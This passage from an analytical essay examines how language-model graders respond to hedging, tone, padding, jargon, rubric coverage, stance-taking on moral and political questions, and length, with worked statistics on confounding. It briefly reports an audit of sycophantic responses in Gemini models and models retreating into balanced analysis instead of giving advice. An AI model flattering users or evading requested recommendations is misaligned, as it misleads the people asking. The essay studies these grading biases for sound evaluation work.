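Expressing doubt hurt the correct answer most, but expressing certainty also hurt it. Stronger graders were less affected in this test, though not always in the other one, where graders checked a single answer against a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 73.7% when they expressed doubt. Human judges who did the same task with a sample of 100 answers were right 87.3% of the time with plain answers and 87.0% with ones that expressed doubt.

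Hedging can reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the grader, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers.

Most of this looks like a real fault, particularly when the grader has the reference answer. But the doubt in these answers was artificial. Lee and colleagues chose the phrases by how often language models use them, regardless of whether there was anything to doubt. One altered answer begins "I'm not sure" and then correctly gives 53 as the first prime number after 50. A grader choosing the more helpful of two correct answers can reasonably prefer the one without a pointless disclaimer. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) criticizes earlier research for not distinguishing a show of hesitancy from a genuine signal of uncertainty, and that criticism applies here.

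These graders are old, and more recent studies have tested related questions rather than repeating the experiment. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compared hedged and confident job interview answers with the same technical content. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated 7 of 11 confident interviews as showing at least basic competence, but only 2 of 11 hedged ones. With so few interviews, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, but it is in the same direction as the earlier results.

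*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one answer in a pair more assertive. With an ordinary prompt, this raised the probability of a verdict for that answer by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the grader. The increase was 0.08 to 0.14 with a prompt containing rubric dimensions, and 0.02 or less with the most resistant prompt. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that certainty lowers an answer's score. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues inserted stock phrases, which can sound odd. For example, "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds" is stranger than the plain statement but no more assertive.

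For the family question, "I would tell her" is therefore probably safer than either "I'm not sure, but perhaps tell her" or "I am absolutely certain that you should tell her". But none of these studies used questions about values, and some graders' instructions call for balance on political questions.

### Tone, invented sources and filler

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on presentation. Its graders include five from 2026: two Claude models (Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers compared pairs of answers, one better than the other, before and after changing one of them. In the tests of tone and padding, both answers to a maths or science question were correct, but one was clearer.

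When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, its share of verdicts fell by 55 to 77 percentage points, depending on the grader. This large drop isn't clearly a bias. One of the angry rewrites begins by asking whether the writer has to spell it out, which is unpleasant and makes the arithmetic harder to follow. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have affected clarity as well as tone. A sad or sympathetic tone would also suit an answer about a family's debts better than one about the price of a car.

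In a separate set of questions, invented citations lowered the better answer's share by 32 to 39 points with the newer graders. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older grader, slightly favoured answers with these citations. The newer graders' lower preference may be reasonable, since some of the citations were implausible. The study didn't include real citations for comparison.

All five newer graders also penalised padding. Adding redundant phrases to the better answer lowered its share of their verdicts by 10 to 19 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose padded answers more often. This is clearer evidence against filler than the slight preference Claude Sonnet 4 showed in the earlier padding test. However, the prompt told graders to ignore length, and some added phrases were annoyingly chatty, so the result may not extend to smoother padding. It also doesn't show how these graders would treat a long answer with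 useful extra advice.

### Elaborate wording with and without content

A more elaborate sentence sometimes tells the reader more. Here are four invented pairs for the family question:

| Difference | Plainer | More elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact term | If she signed the loan too, she shares responsibility for it. | If she signed the loan too, she may be jointly and severally liable for it. |
| Needed qualification | Tell her. | Tell her, once you are sure the debts are real. |
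| Needlessly long words | She could lose money. | She is potentially susceptible to adverse pecuniary ramifications. |
| Empty hedge | I would tell her. | It could perhaps be argued that telling her might merit consideration. |

The legal term in the first pair means that the lender could pursue the sister for the whole debt, while the plainer sentence could mean that she owes only half. An answer for a general reader should explain the term without losing that point. The qualification in the second pair could stop the asker from passing on a false rumour. The longer sentence in the third pair adds no information. The hedge in the last pair makes the recommendation hard to find without identifying any doubt that the asker could resolve.

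The studies of wording mostly don't separate these cases. OpRaise's measures of vocabulary would count "liable" and "pecuniary" in the same way, although only one of them is needed. The jargon in the exercise example is excessive, but "adipocyte lipolysis" (the breakdown of fat in fat cells) names a mechanism that the plain answer leaves out. Lee and colleagues tested expressions of doubt that gave no reason, so their results don't show whether graders would mark down a condition such as "once you are sure the debts are real". A grader told to penalise jargon and hedging could also penalise exact terms and necessary conditions.

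## Whether short answers with a clear stance score well on value questions

How well a short answer with a clear stance scores on a value question depends mostly on what the evaluator asks the grader to reward. If the grader checks a long list of considerations, the short answer loses points for whatever it leaves out, and the stance earns little. A grader that judges overall quality can give the short answer a high score if it gives reasons for its stance. On political questions, the evaluator may want balance, in which case a clear stance can count against an answer of any length.

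### Grading by coverage

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and had 53 experts in moral philosophy write the rubrics. In about 59% of the dilemmas, the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made with care. In the rest, an AI system has to make a decision itself. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma, each weighted from −3 to +3. A weight of −3 marks an error that makes the answer harmful or invalid, and +3 marks something the answer must include to avoid being fundamentally flawed.

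Of the criteria, 39% are about identifying relevant considerations, 24% about weighing and connecting them, and 13% about reasoning clearly and systematically. Only 16% are about a helpful outcome, and most of the credit for taking a stance would come from these. The remaining 8% are about avoiding harmful advice.

Even the helpful-outcome criteria don't always require a stance. Under the experts' instructions, a rubric could accept an answer that explains the trade-offs between several valid options without choosing one, and this was expected mainly in the advice dilemmas. A rubric for the question about the sister's debts might therefore give the unclear answer full marks on the helpful-outcome criteria.

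The grader is GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It receives the answer and one criterion, and returns only yes or no. Chiu and colleagues chose it after comparing many candidate graders' verdicts with 7,176 expert verdicts. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to yes and no verdicts and reaches 100 when all verdicts match. GPT-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as a second human expert did, scoring 77.2 overall compared with 74.9.

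The experts may have agreed with each other less than the paper suggests. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But if two people say yes equally often, a macro-F1 of 74.9 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.50. Many individual verdicts are probably debatable, even if some errors average out over 23 criteria.

### The score and the printed equation

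Chiu and colleagues describe a score from 0 to 100, where an answer gets 100 if it meets every positively weighted criterion and no negatively weighted ones, and 0 if it does the reverse. This matches the formula from Mahmoud and colleagues for the family rubric, which also gives credit for avoiding errors.

The equation printed in the paper does something else:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j \operatorname{sgn}(p_j)\, r_j\, p_j}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

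Here $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, $\operatorname{sgn}(p_j)$ is the sign of that weight, and $r_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and −1 if it doesn't. Multiplying a weight by its own sign always gives a positive number, so meeting a negative criterion raises the score. Suppose a rubric has one criterion worth +3 and one worth −3. An answer that meets only the first gets (3 − 3)/6 = 0, while one that meets both gets the maximum score of 1, even though it commits the serious error that the −3 criterion is meant to penalize.

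Chiu and colleagues explain in an appendix why they rejected the scoring formula from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. HealthBench divides by the positive weights only and turns scores below zero into zero. An answer that does nothing right therefore gets the same score as one that also makes a serious error. The equation printed in their paper separates these two answers, but it gives the higher score to the one with the error.

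The printed equation probably contains a misprint that didn't affect the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking satisfied only about a third of the criteria, so the equation as printed would give it a negative score. Its published score is 36.1, which is consistent with the verbal description.

### How much a stance is worth

The paper prints one full rubric, for a dilemma about a Himalayan expedition. The leader can push on to the summit for medical research or turn back because a climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 criteria with a total weight of 51. Three of them reward taking a stance and supporting it: stating a clear conclusion (+3), explaining how the reasoning justifies it (+3), and confirming that it fits the values in the analysis (+2).

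That makes 8 points out of 51. Another 6 are for avoiding two errors. The remaining 37 are spread over 15 criteria for mentioning or weighing particular considerations, such as the risk to grant funding, the damage to reputations, and the fact that Alex is the strongest climber. An answer that meets all 15 and avoids both errors, but never says whether to turn back, would score 43 out of 51, or 84 on the 100-point scale.

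A short answer that recommends turning back might earn all 8 points for its conclusion, a total of 9 for summing up the dilemma, weighing research against safety and identifying the main risk, and 6 for avoiding the errors. Its score would be 23 out of 51, or about 45%. Many people would find it more useful than a longer answer for someone with minutes to decide before the weather turns.

One of the two errors is claiming that pushing forward or turning back is always correct, which carries a 3-point penalty. Since a clear conclusion earns 3 points, the grader has to distinguish "turn back" from "turning back is always right". A condition such as "unless his symptoms clear up" should make that easy, and a short answer has room for one.

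The size of the rubric also affects which answer scores higher. Under the invented five-item rubric for the family question, the short clear answer could get 11 of the 12 points because it recommends telling the sister, says that she could lose money, advises making sure of the facts, and makes nothing up about the husband. The unclear long answer gets 8. But suppose the evaluator adds 15 more considerations worth 2 points each, and the short answer mentions three of them while the long one mentions ten. The short answer would then get 17 out of 42 (0.40) and the long one 28 (0.67).

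### Longer reasoning and longer answers

*MoReBench* mostly grades thinking traces, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. For closed models these tend to be summaries of the actual trace. Chiu and colleagues also graded the final answers, which matter more to someone evaluating what a user reads. The two sets of results differ in several of the model families that they tested. Lengths here are in characters, and the smaller model comes second in each pair:

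| Model | Trace score | Trace length | Answer score | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 1,272 | 65.5 | 2,274 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.1 | 1,898 | 63.4 | 2,069 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 50.8 | 1,272 | 69.9 | 6,213 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 57.7 | 2,338 | 71.7 | 5,071 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8 | 3,164 | 77.6 | 5,995 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.3 | 3,691 | 75.4 | 5,973 |

In all three families, the smaller model wrote longer traces and scored higher. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models can do more of the reasoning without writing it down, while smaller ones spell out intermediate steps that meet more criteria. After they corrected for length, the larger model scored higher in all three families, as did the largest GPT-5 model compared with its smaller versions. Gemini was an exception. The reversal is consistent with their explanation but isn't strong evidence for it, because dividing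 by length favours shorter traces whatever the reason for the original scores.

The pattern mostly disappears in the final answers. The larger Claude and Qwen models scored higher than the smaller ones, contrary to the paper's text. The smaller GPT-oss model scored higher than the larger one, but its answer was shorter.

Across the 14 models that Chiu and colleagues tested, the average length of a model's final answers correlates with its score at about 0.75. This correlation depends almost entirely on the two Claude models and drops to about 0.12 without them, so it is not strong evidence that longer answers score higher. Claude's answers averaged roughly 2,200 characters, while every other model's averaged more than 4,000.

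A plausible explanation is that answers need a certain length to meet most of the criteria, and text beyond that adds little. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern with spoken replies. But results from two models from one company can't establish this explanation, because Claude's answers may have differed from the others in more than length. The gap is also fairly modest, as Claude's answers were about 40% as long as the others and scored about nine points lower.

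The short, clear answer about the sister is only around 300 characters long, much shorter than anything in this comparison. If a good coverage score requires a minimum length, this answer is very likely too short.

### Detached analysis

*MoReBench* also contains some evidence that failing to commit to a stance lowers scores. On average, the thinking traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harm, 53.6% for a clear process, 52.7% for identifying considerations, 50.1% for a helpful outcome and 47.9% for a logical process. These averages come from the paper's table. The paper's text reports lower averages for the same results, but those don't match the figures for the individual models.

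Claude Opus 4.1 met 32.3% of the helpful-outcome criteria, while GPT-5-mini met 71.1%. Chiu and colleagues read traces from Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 and found that the models often gave a detached analysis and ended with a compromise instead of concrete steps.

In one dilemma, an AI that manages medical supplies has to choose between giving away COVID tests and selling them cheaply to fund the development of better ones. Opus listed the considerations and then planned to "provide a balanced analysis". The grader marked this as failing the criterion for offering actionable steps. Qwen3-30B passed, with suggestions such as free tests for the poorest people and a small charge for everyone else.

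However, the criterion rewards practical suggestions, so Qwen didn't get the point for taking a clear stance. An answer can make practical suggestions without choosing a side, or vice versa. In its trace, Qwen explicitly rejects the choice between the two options and looks for a mixture.

A model that plans a balanced analysis in its trace may also still take a stance in its final answer, so an evaluator who grades only the traces could wrongly conclude that it never commits. In its final answers, Opus satisfied 67.4% of the helpful-outcome criteria, much closer to the average of 73.0%.

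### Answers of equal length

To check that the rubrics measure more than length, Chiu and colleagues had six experts write three arguments of about 500 words for each of 30 dilemmas. The instructions described the low-quality version as the reasoning of an average middle schooler, the medium one as that of a college student, and the high-quality one as that of a trained philosopher. All three had to recommend an action.

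Chiu and colleagues report that the scores differed significantly with quality. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, the rubrics did not separate medium-quality from high-quality reasoning well. If so, they may be more useful for identifying poor reasoning than for ranking good answers.

Keeping the length equal rules out length as the explanation for the differences, but not coverage. The instructions asked for the high-quality version to analyze all relevant considerations and affected parties, and for the low-quality version to ignore important ones. The test therefore shows that arguments containing more considerations score higher on a rubric made largely of considerations. Including an argument that covers few considerations but weighs them well would have made the test more informative.

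A second group of five experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. The original high-quality arguments averaged 0.53 and the opposing ones 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the rubrics don't favour one line of reasoning.

The design can't fully support that conclusion. In each dilemma, the first group defended a conclusion chosen at random and the second group defended the other one. Even if every rubric strongly favoured one side, each group would be on the favoured side about half the time, so the two averages would be similar. A better test would compare the scores of the two arguments within each dilemma and check how far apart they usually are. The result shows that the rubrics can give similar average scores to people who disagree, but an individual rubric may still favour one side.

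The experts also scored surprisingly low. If their scores are on the same scale as the published results, trained philosophers writing carefully at 500 words got about 54, while the models' final answers averaged 72.3. The models' answers were longer on average, but the two Claude models scored 63 to 66 with answers that were probably somewhat shorter than 500 words. The comparison is rough because the experts covered only 30 dilemmas, but it suggests that models are better than philosophers at fitting many listed considerations into a limited space, which may not be the same as reasoning better.

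### Whether listing considerations is moral reasoning

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object to reading these scores as a measure of moral reasoning. They argue that reasoning about a dilemma means organising the relevant considerations into a coherent analysis that follows a particular normative path, not listing as many as possible. No single answer will contain everything that matters morally, so an omission doesn't show that the model failed to understand the problem.

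This objection applies directly to short answers. Someone who writes four sentences about the sister's debts has to leave things out, and may have considered the harm to the marriage but judged it less important than her exposure to the debts. A coverage grader can't distinguish this from not having thought of the marriage at all, but neither can a reader, unless the answer gives some sign of it. An answer that leaves out a decisive consideration deserves a lower score whatever the writer had in mind.

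To find out what models know, Zhu and Lazar gave them the same task as the philosophers, which was to write a rubric. They then had GPT-oss-120b check how much of the human rubric each model's rubric covered:

| Model | Coverage by its rubric | Score for its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
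| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |

The models can identify many considerations that they leave out of their answers. When they wrote rubrics, the small models covered about as much as the large ones, although their ordinary answers scored much lower. A low coverage score can therefore reflect which considerations a model included, or how it interpreted the task, more than which ones it can identify.

But Zhu and Lazar's own objection limits what this shows. A rubric is a list of considerations. If listing considerations isn't moral reasoning, then writing a good rubric isn't either, though it is evidence of some of the knowledge moral reasoning needs. Zhu and Lazar partly accept this, saying that the current rubric method can't test whether a recommendation coheres with the reasons for it.

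### Rewriting the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human criteria are too specific. The instructions had asked for criteria that most good answers would meet, rather than points specific to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this requirement and proposed a new version of each one that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. This process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%.

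With the new rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the wording of the rubrics explains much of the apparent weakness in the models' reasoning.

The rise in scores alone doesn't show that the old criteria were wrong, because a more general criterion is nearly always easier to meet. In the family example, an evaluator might replace "mentions that the debts could fall on the sister" with "considers how the debts affect the sister". An answer that says only that she will be upset would meet the second criterion but not the first, even though the financial risk is probably the main reason to tell her.

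Pairs of criteria that make nearly the same point provide better evidence. Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 human criteria with model-written ones and applied both to the same answers. The answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model version 89.4%. The gap narrowed to four points among the closest matches. The human version typically included an extra requirement, such as a qualifying word or an explanation of how the consideration affects the conclusion. Some of these additions are poor rubric writing because they put two tests into one criterion. Others, such as the required explanation, may distinguish answers that reason about considerations from answers that only list them.

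The new rubrics also distinguish less between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 with them, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Small models may reason about these dilemmas nearly as well as large ones, but it seems at least as likely that the criteria have become too easy to show a difference. Rewriting the criteria could have favoured the models that did it, but GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.3, both close to the average gain.

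Zhu and Lazar make a good case that a score of 60 or 70 on *MoReBench* doesn't show poor moral reasoning, and the experts' own scores of 0.53 and 0.55 support it. Their case that models reason well is weaker, because the main evidence is that models know the considerations and can meet general criteria. The rewritten rubrics would probably help short answers somewhat, since a brief mention is more likely to satisfy a general criterion, but a short answer would still lose points for every consideration it skips.

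Model-written rubrics might also give a little more credit for a well-supported stance. On 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar compared the criteria that appeared only in a model's rubric with those that appeared only in the human one. The model-only criteria included 816 about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, compared with 102 among the human-only criteria. But they also included more about framing the dilemma in a balanced way (597, compared with 103), which an answer can do without taking a stance.

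### Grading by overall quality

A grader without a list of considerations has more freedom to reward a short answer. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of grading in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, using about 900 questions that people disagree on, including moral dilemmas, social norms, political controversies and matters of taste. For each question, a model wrote two answers with opposing stances, each limited to 100 words. Another copy of the same model then graded them with the general prompts from Zheng and colleagues.

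The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3.1. Each graded pointwise, from 0 to 10, and pairwise, with ties allowed. The 100-word limit was meant to reduce the effect of length, but it also makes the study unusually relevant to short answers like the clear one about the sister, which has 64 words.

Radharapu and colleagues first tried one-word answers such as "yes" or "disagree", with GPT-4o as the grader. These answers have the clearest stance possible but got very low scores, so a clear stance alone is not enough, at least for this grader. The low scores seem right if the grader is supposed to assess reasoning, because a single word contains none.

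The longer answers did much better. In the pointwise test, answers that took opposing stances often got similar, high scores. Radharapu and colleagues concluded from the graders' explanations that scores depended more on how well an answer was reasoned and presented than on which side it took. A committed answer of up to 100 words can therefore score well when the grader isn't comparing it with a longer one.

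The study didn't vary reasoning and presentation separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed to this. The same model wrote and graded the answers, so it may have rated its own style as good writing. Every answer took a side, so the study doesn't show whether a grader would have scored an uncommitted answer of the same length lower or higher.

Research on human readers provides some indirect evidence. Zhu and Lazar cite Dillion and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model can rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. But readers may take a fuller or more fluent answer as a sign of expertise, so this result is evidence about concise advice only if the answers were about equally long.

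This evidence doesn't establish whether a short, clear answer scores higher than a long, unclear one. Testing that would require varying length and clarity of stance together, which neither Radharapu and colleagues nor Chiu and colleagues did. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference for vague answers, which is a reason to expect the short, clear answer to score lower, though their questions on vagueness were not about values.

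### Whether graders favour the stances they share

A short, clear answer makes its position obvious, which could raise or lower its score if the grader has a position too. Radharapu and colleagues found signs that graders do have positions when they see both answers at once. These graders declared far fewer ties than expected, given how often the same models answered the questions neutrally. In moral dilemmas, they often relied on utilitarian reasoning, such as saving more lives. On matters of taste, one defended watching sport on television because it is convenient.

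In the pointwise test, results for moral dilemmas and social norms varied by model. Some graders gave the two sides equal scores more often than they gave neutral answers themselves, and others less often. The grading format may therefore matter a good deal for value questions. A grader comparing a "tell her" answer with a "don't tell her" answer must call a tie or pick a side, and it can easily pick based on its own view of the dilemma. If it sees only one answer, it can credit a sound argument without deciding who is right.

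Picking a side doesn't prove that the grader is biased, because one of the two answers may have been better. For example, the model that wrote them may argue more persuasively for the position it prefers.

Radharapu and colleagues also had two models debate each question for three rounds while a third picked the winner. Changing the debaters had little effect on how often a given grader called a tie. This shows that some graders are consistently more willing to call a tie than others. The researchers infer that graders stick to their own stance however persuasive the debate is, but the share of ties can't show this, because a grader could call the same number of ties with different debaters while choosing different winners.

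For the family question, a grader biased against outsiders getting involved in other people's marriages might rank a "don't tell her" answer above a "tell her" answer with equally good reasons. This bias would affect the long, unclear answer less because it gives no recommendation. That could be an advantage in pairwise grading, but none of these experiments included such an answer.

### Grading by balance

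Evaluations of political bias often measure an answer's political position, or whether the model treats the two sides alike, rather than the answer's quality. A clear stance affects the results of these two approaches very differently.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) takes the first approach. Its graders score models' roleplay answers on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning and negative numbers mean right-leaning. To guard against any single grader's lean, the study averages the scores from three graders: Grok-4.1, the furthest right in the study's earlier tests; GPT-4.1-mini, the furthest left; and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was relatively central.

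The study checked the graders with three control answers. The clearly left-leaning one averaged +50.1, the clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one +15.5. An evaluator that treats zero as the ideal would heavily penalise a clear stance in either direction, and extra length would help only if it moved the answer towards the centre. A short answer that sets out both sides in two sentences could score very well.

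Zero may not be the right target, however, since the graders scored the balanced answer somewhat to the left of it. The left-leaning answer is 35 points from the balanced one and the right-leaning answer is 78, so by that measure the right-leaning answer would be more than twice as biased. But there was only one control of each kind, so the right-leaning answer may just have been more extreme, or the balanced one may have leaned slightly left. The three graders' scores were close, but that could be because the models share a bias.

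*Poli-Bias* (2026) takes the second approach, for international conflicts. Its grader, a Claude model, compares a model's answers to two versions of a scenario, each about a different country. It scores the pair from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of bias, supports the scores with quotations from both answers, and names the country that any inconsistency favours. Refusing to answer one version counts as unequal treatment unless the model also refuses the other.

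In this kind of evaluation, a clear stance doesn't lower a model's score as long as the model takes it consistently. A model could condemn one country's invasion in a single sentence and get a perfect score if it also condemned the same invasion by the other country. But a model that never commits to anything can also get a perfect score. The evaluation measures fairness between countries, so an evaluator who also wants useful or well-reasoned answers needs another test.

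The study checked its grader in three ways. GLM-4.7, a second grader from a different company, produced consistent rankings of the models. Hiding the names of the countries had only a minor effect on the scores, which suggests that they didn't depend much on any bias the grader had about particular countries. Two people also judged 50 pairs without seeing the grader's verdicts and agreed with it reasonably well.

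Balance is a sensible goal for only some questions. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement among people isn't always a reason for a model to stay neutral. Many users would rather not have a chatbot tell them how to vote, but someone who asks whether to tell their sister about hidden debts has asked for a recommendation, and an evaluator shouldn't mark the answer down for giving one.

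The consistency test also applies to the family question. An evaluator could ask the same model, "Should I tell my brother that his wife is hiding debts?" and have a grader compare the two recommendations. If the model says to tell the sister but not the brother, and nothing else differs, something is probably wrong. A short, clear answer makes this comparison easy because the recommendation is in the first sentence, while the unclear answer would give the grader nothing to compare.

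## Reading a correlation between length and score

An evaluator who already has grades can look for a length effect in them before running new tests. The obvious check, comparing the average grades of short and long answers, can be badly misleading.

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 answers to the question about the sister's debts and has a model grader mark each from 1 to 10. Half are about as long as the short versions and half run to about 300 words. The numbers are invented:

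| | Clear stance | Unclear stance | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7.4 (80 answers) | 5.1 (20 answers) | 6.94 |
| Long | 7.8 (20 answers) | 6.6 (80 answers) | 6.84 |

Long answers score 0.4 points higher than short ones among the clear answers and 1.5 points higher among the unclear ones. Short answers still average 0.10 points more overall, so the overall averages alone make it seem that the grader slightly rewards brevity.

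This happens because 80% of the short answers are clear, but only 20% of the long ones are. Clear answers score 2.3 points higher among the short answers and 1.2 points higher among the long, an average of 1.75. Short answers therefore gain 0.6 × 1.75 = 1.05 points from being clear more often. They lose 0.95 points, the average of 0.4 and 1.5, from being short. The difference is the 0.10 in the table. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

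The four separate averages are more useful than the overall ones because they show that the short clear answers scored 0.8 points higher than the long unclear ones, which is probably what the evaluator wanted to know. They don't establish length bias, though, because the long clear answers may have got their extra 0.4 points for useful advice.

### Plotting the grades

Plotting grade against length, with a different colour for each stance, would show the problem. The clear answers would form a higher group, mostly on the left, and the unclear answers a lower group, mostly on the right. Grades would rise with length within each group, but a single line through all 200 points would be almost flat.

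Plots can also show curved relationships that a correlation misses. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between length and grade of 0.15 or less, but answers with the top grade of 7 were shorter than those that got a 6. On the same kind of task, the correlation could be positive for one model and negative for another. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the models trained for the study, but didn't score higher. Length and grade can therefore be related in parts of the data even when the overall correlation is weak.

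The shape of the relationship can also change from one question to the next. Saito and colleagues had the chatbot Vicuna write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts and asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of them. GPT-4 favoured the longer answer more as the difference in length grew, and almost always chose it when the difference was large. The trend was smooth for a travel blog and an email to a professor. For a blog post comparing smartphones, GPT-4's choices varied widely when the answers were close in length.

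Saito and colleagues used creative prompts partly because answers in other categories varied too little in length. An evaluator can have the same problem. If every answer is between 250 and 350 words, a correlation near zero is almost no evidence of how the grader would score a 60-word answer.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Some questions need longer answers than others, and answers to some questions get higher grades whatever their length. A single correlation across all questions mixes those differences with any effect of length, so the next step is to compare answers to the same question, or at least to the same kind of question.

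*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, found a much stronger correlation between length and score within two categories of prompts than across all the responses. Model graders scored 1,200 responses for sycophancy, so a high score was bad. Across all the responses, the rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of values and ignores the exact distances between them, was +0.178. It was +0.548 for prompts that put pressure on the model by appealing to authority, and +0.510 for prompts that contained unethical proposals.

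The researchers couldn't tell whether longer responses scored higher because of their length or because they contained more flattery, which adds length. In one category, where users sought validation, the correlation between length and score was −0.163, because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. The researchers count this as evidence against an effect of length alone. That seems right, but length could still raise scores slightly in every category, with the effect of content outweighing it in this one.

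Comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove differences between writers. This matters in Lin's study of exam grading, which used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from maths to civics. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered every question at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which made six writers. The same six configurations then graded each answer three times against the exam's rubric. They also graded an empty sheet, which always got zero, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks.

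Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74, depending on the grader. These correlations alone don't establish that all six graders strongly preferred length, though an evaluator who looked only at them would probably conclude that.

### Comparing writers

The averages for the two model families suggest that length itself did not raise scores. Sonnet's answers were about 520 characters long and Luna's about 230, but their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 of full marks for Sonnet and 0.868 for Luna. Luna's average rose from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort while its answers stayed about the same length. Lin concludes that the graders rewarded coverage, and that length is a proxy for coverage only among answers to the same question.

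In Lin's data, the correlation within questions suggests an advantage for long answers that the comparison of writers doesn't confirm. The family example had the opposite problem, since its overall averages hid an advantage for long answers.

Length could have affected the scores even though the averages were equal. Sonnet's answers could have been slightly worse than Luna's but received extra credit for length. Human marks could have ruled this out, but no human marked the answers.

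Lin's two results are also harder to reconcile than the explanation suggests, because both families answered every question. If Sonnet's three answers were always the longest, and the families did equally well on every question, the correlation could hardly be much above 0.5. Perhaps Sonnet did slightly better on most questions and much worse on a few, which would leave the averages equal. Or the calculation may have included the empty sheet, which is the shortest and lowest-scoring. On a question where the other seven sheets all got the same mark, the empty one would produce a rank correlation of 0.58 by itself. Lin's published data include the length and score of every answer, so this would be easy to check.

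The sample is small, with 24 questions and two model families, and the best writer was close enough to full marks that extra length had little room to help. It is also unclear how far the result applies to questions without an official answer. On twelve of the questions, Lin had the graders mark again with parts of the rubric missing. The measure of reliability was the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers and not disagreement between graders:

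| What the graders had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 |
| Official answer, without criteria | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no real difference, but removing the official answer as well cut reliability from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised the average score by 7.4% of full marks.

The question of whether someone should tell their sister about her husband's debts has no official answer. An evaluator can write criteria for it, but none of the three conditions isolates the effect of criteria without an official answer. Lin's comparison of long and short writers used the full rubric, so graders might have favoured Sonnet's longer answers if they had had nothing to check them against. The exam's essays are probably the closest match to a value question, and on those the graders barely distinguished between the six writers, whose average scores were within 0.04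 of one another however much guidance the graders had.

### Adding terms to a regression

A regression estimates how grades change with length while holding other recorded features constant. For the family example, the simplest useful version is

$$\text{grade} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{long} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{clear}$$

where "long" is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and "clear" is 1 for a clear stance and 0 otherwise. Without the term for stance, $\beta_1$ is −0.10, the misleading difference between the overall averages. With it, $\beta_1$ is +0.95 and $\beta_2$ is +1.75. Even this version hides something, because it gives one length effect for both groups. Adding a term for answers that are both long and clear reproduces all four averages:

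$$\text{grade} = 5.1 + 1.5 \cdot \text{long} + 2.3 \cdot \text{clear} - 1.1 \cdot \text{long} \cdot \text{clear}$$

Length now adds 1.5 points to an unclear answer but only 0.4 to a clear one.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, develop this approach at the UK AI Security Institute. Their aim is to assess the grader and the models it grades in a single analysis. For pairwise grading, their equation for length is

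$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1[\text{pair}_i] + \beta_2[\text{grader}_i] + \beta_3[\text{grader}_i]\, d_i$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $p_i$ | Probability that the grader prefers the first-listed model in comparison $i$ |
| $\beta_0$ | Overall tendency to prefer the first-listed model |
| $\beta_1[\text{pair}_i]$ | Adjustment for which two models wrote the answers |
| $\beta_2[\text{grader}_i]$ | Each grader's own tendency to prefer the first-listed model |
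| $d_i$ | Difference in length between the two answers, in tokens (words or parts of words) |
| $\beta_3[\text{grader}_i]$ | How much each token of that difference moves the grader's choice |

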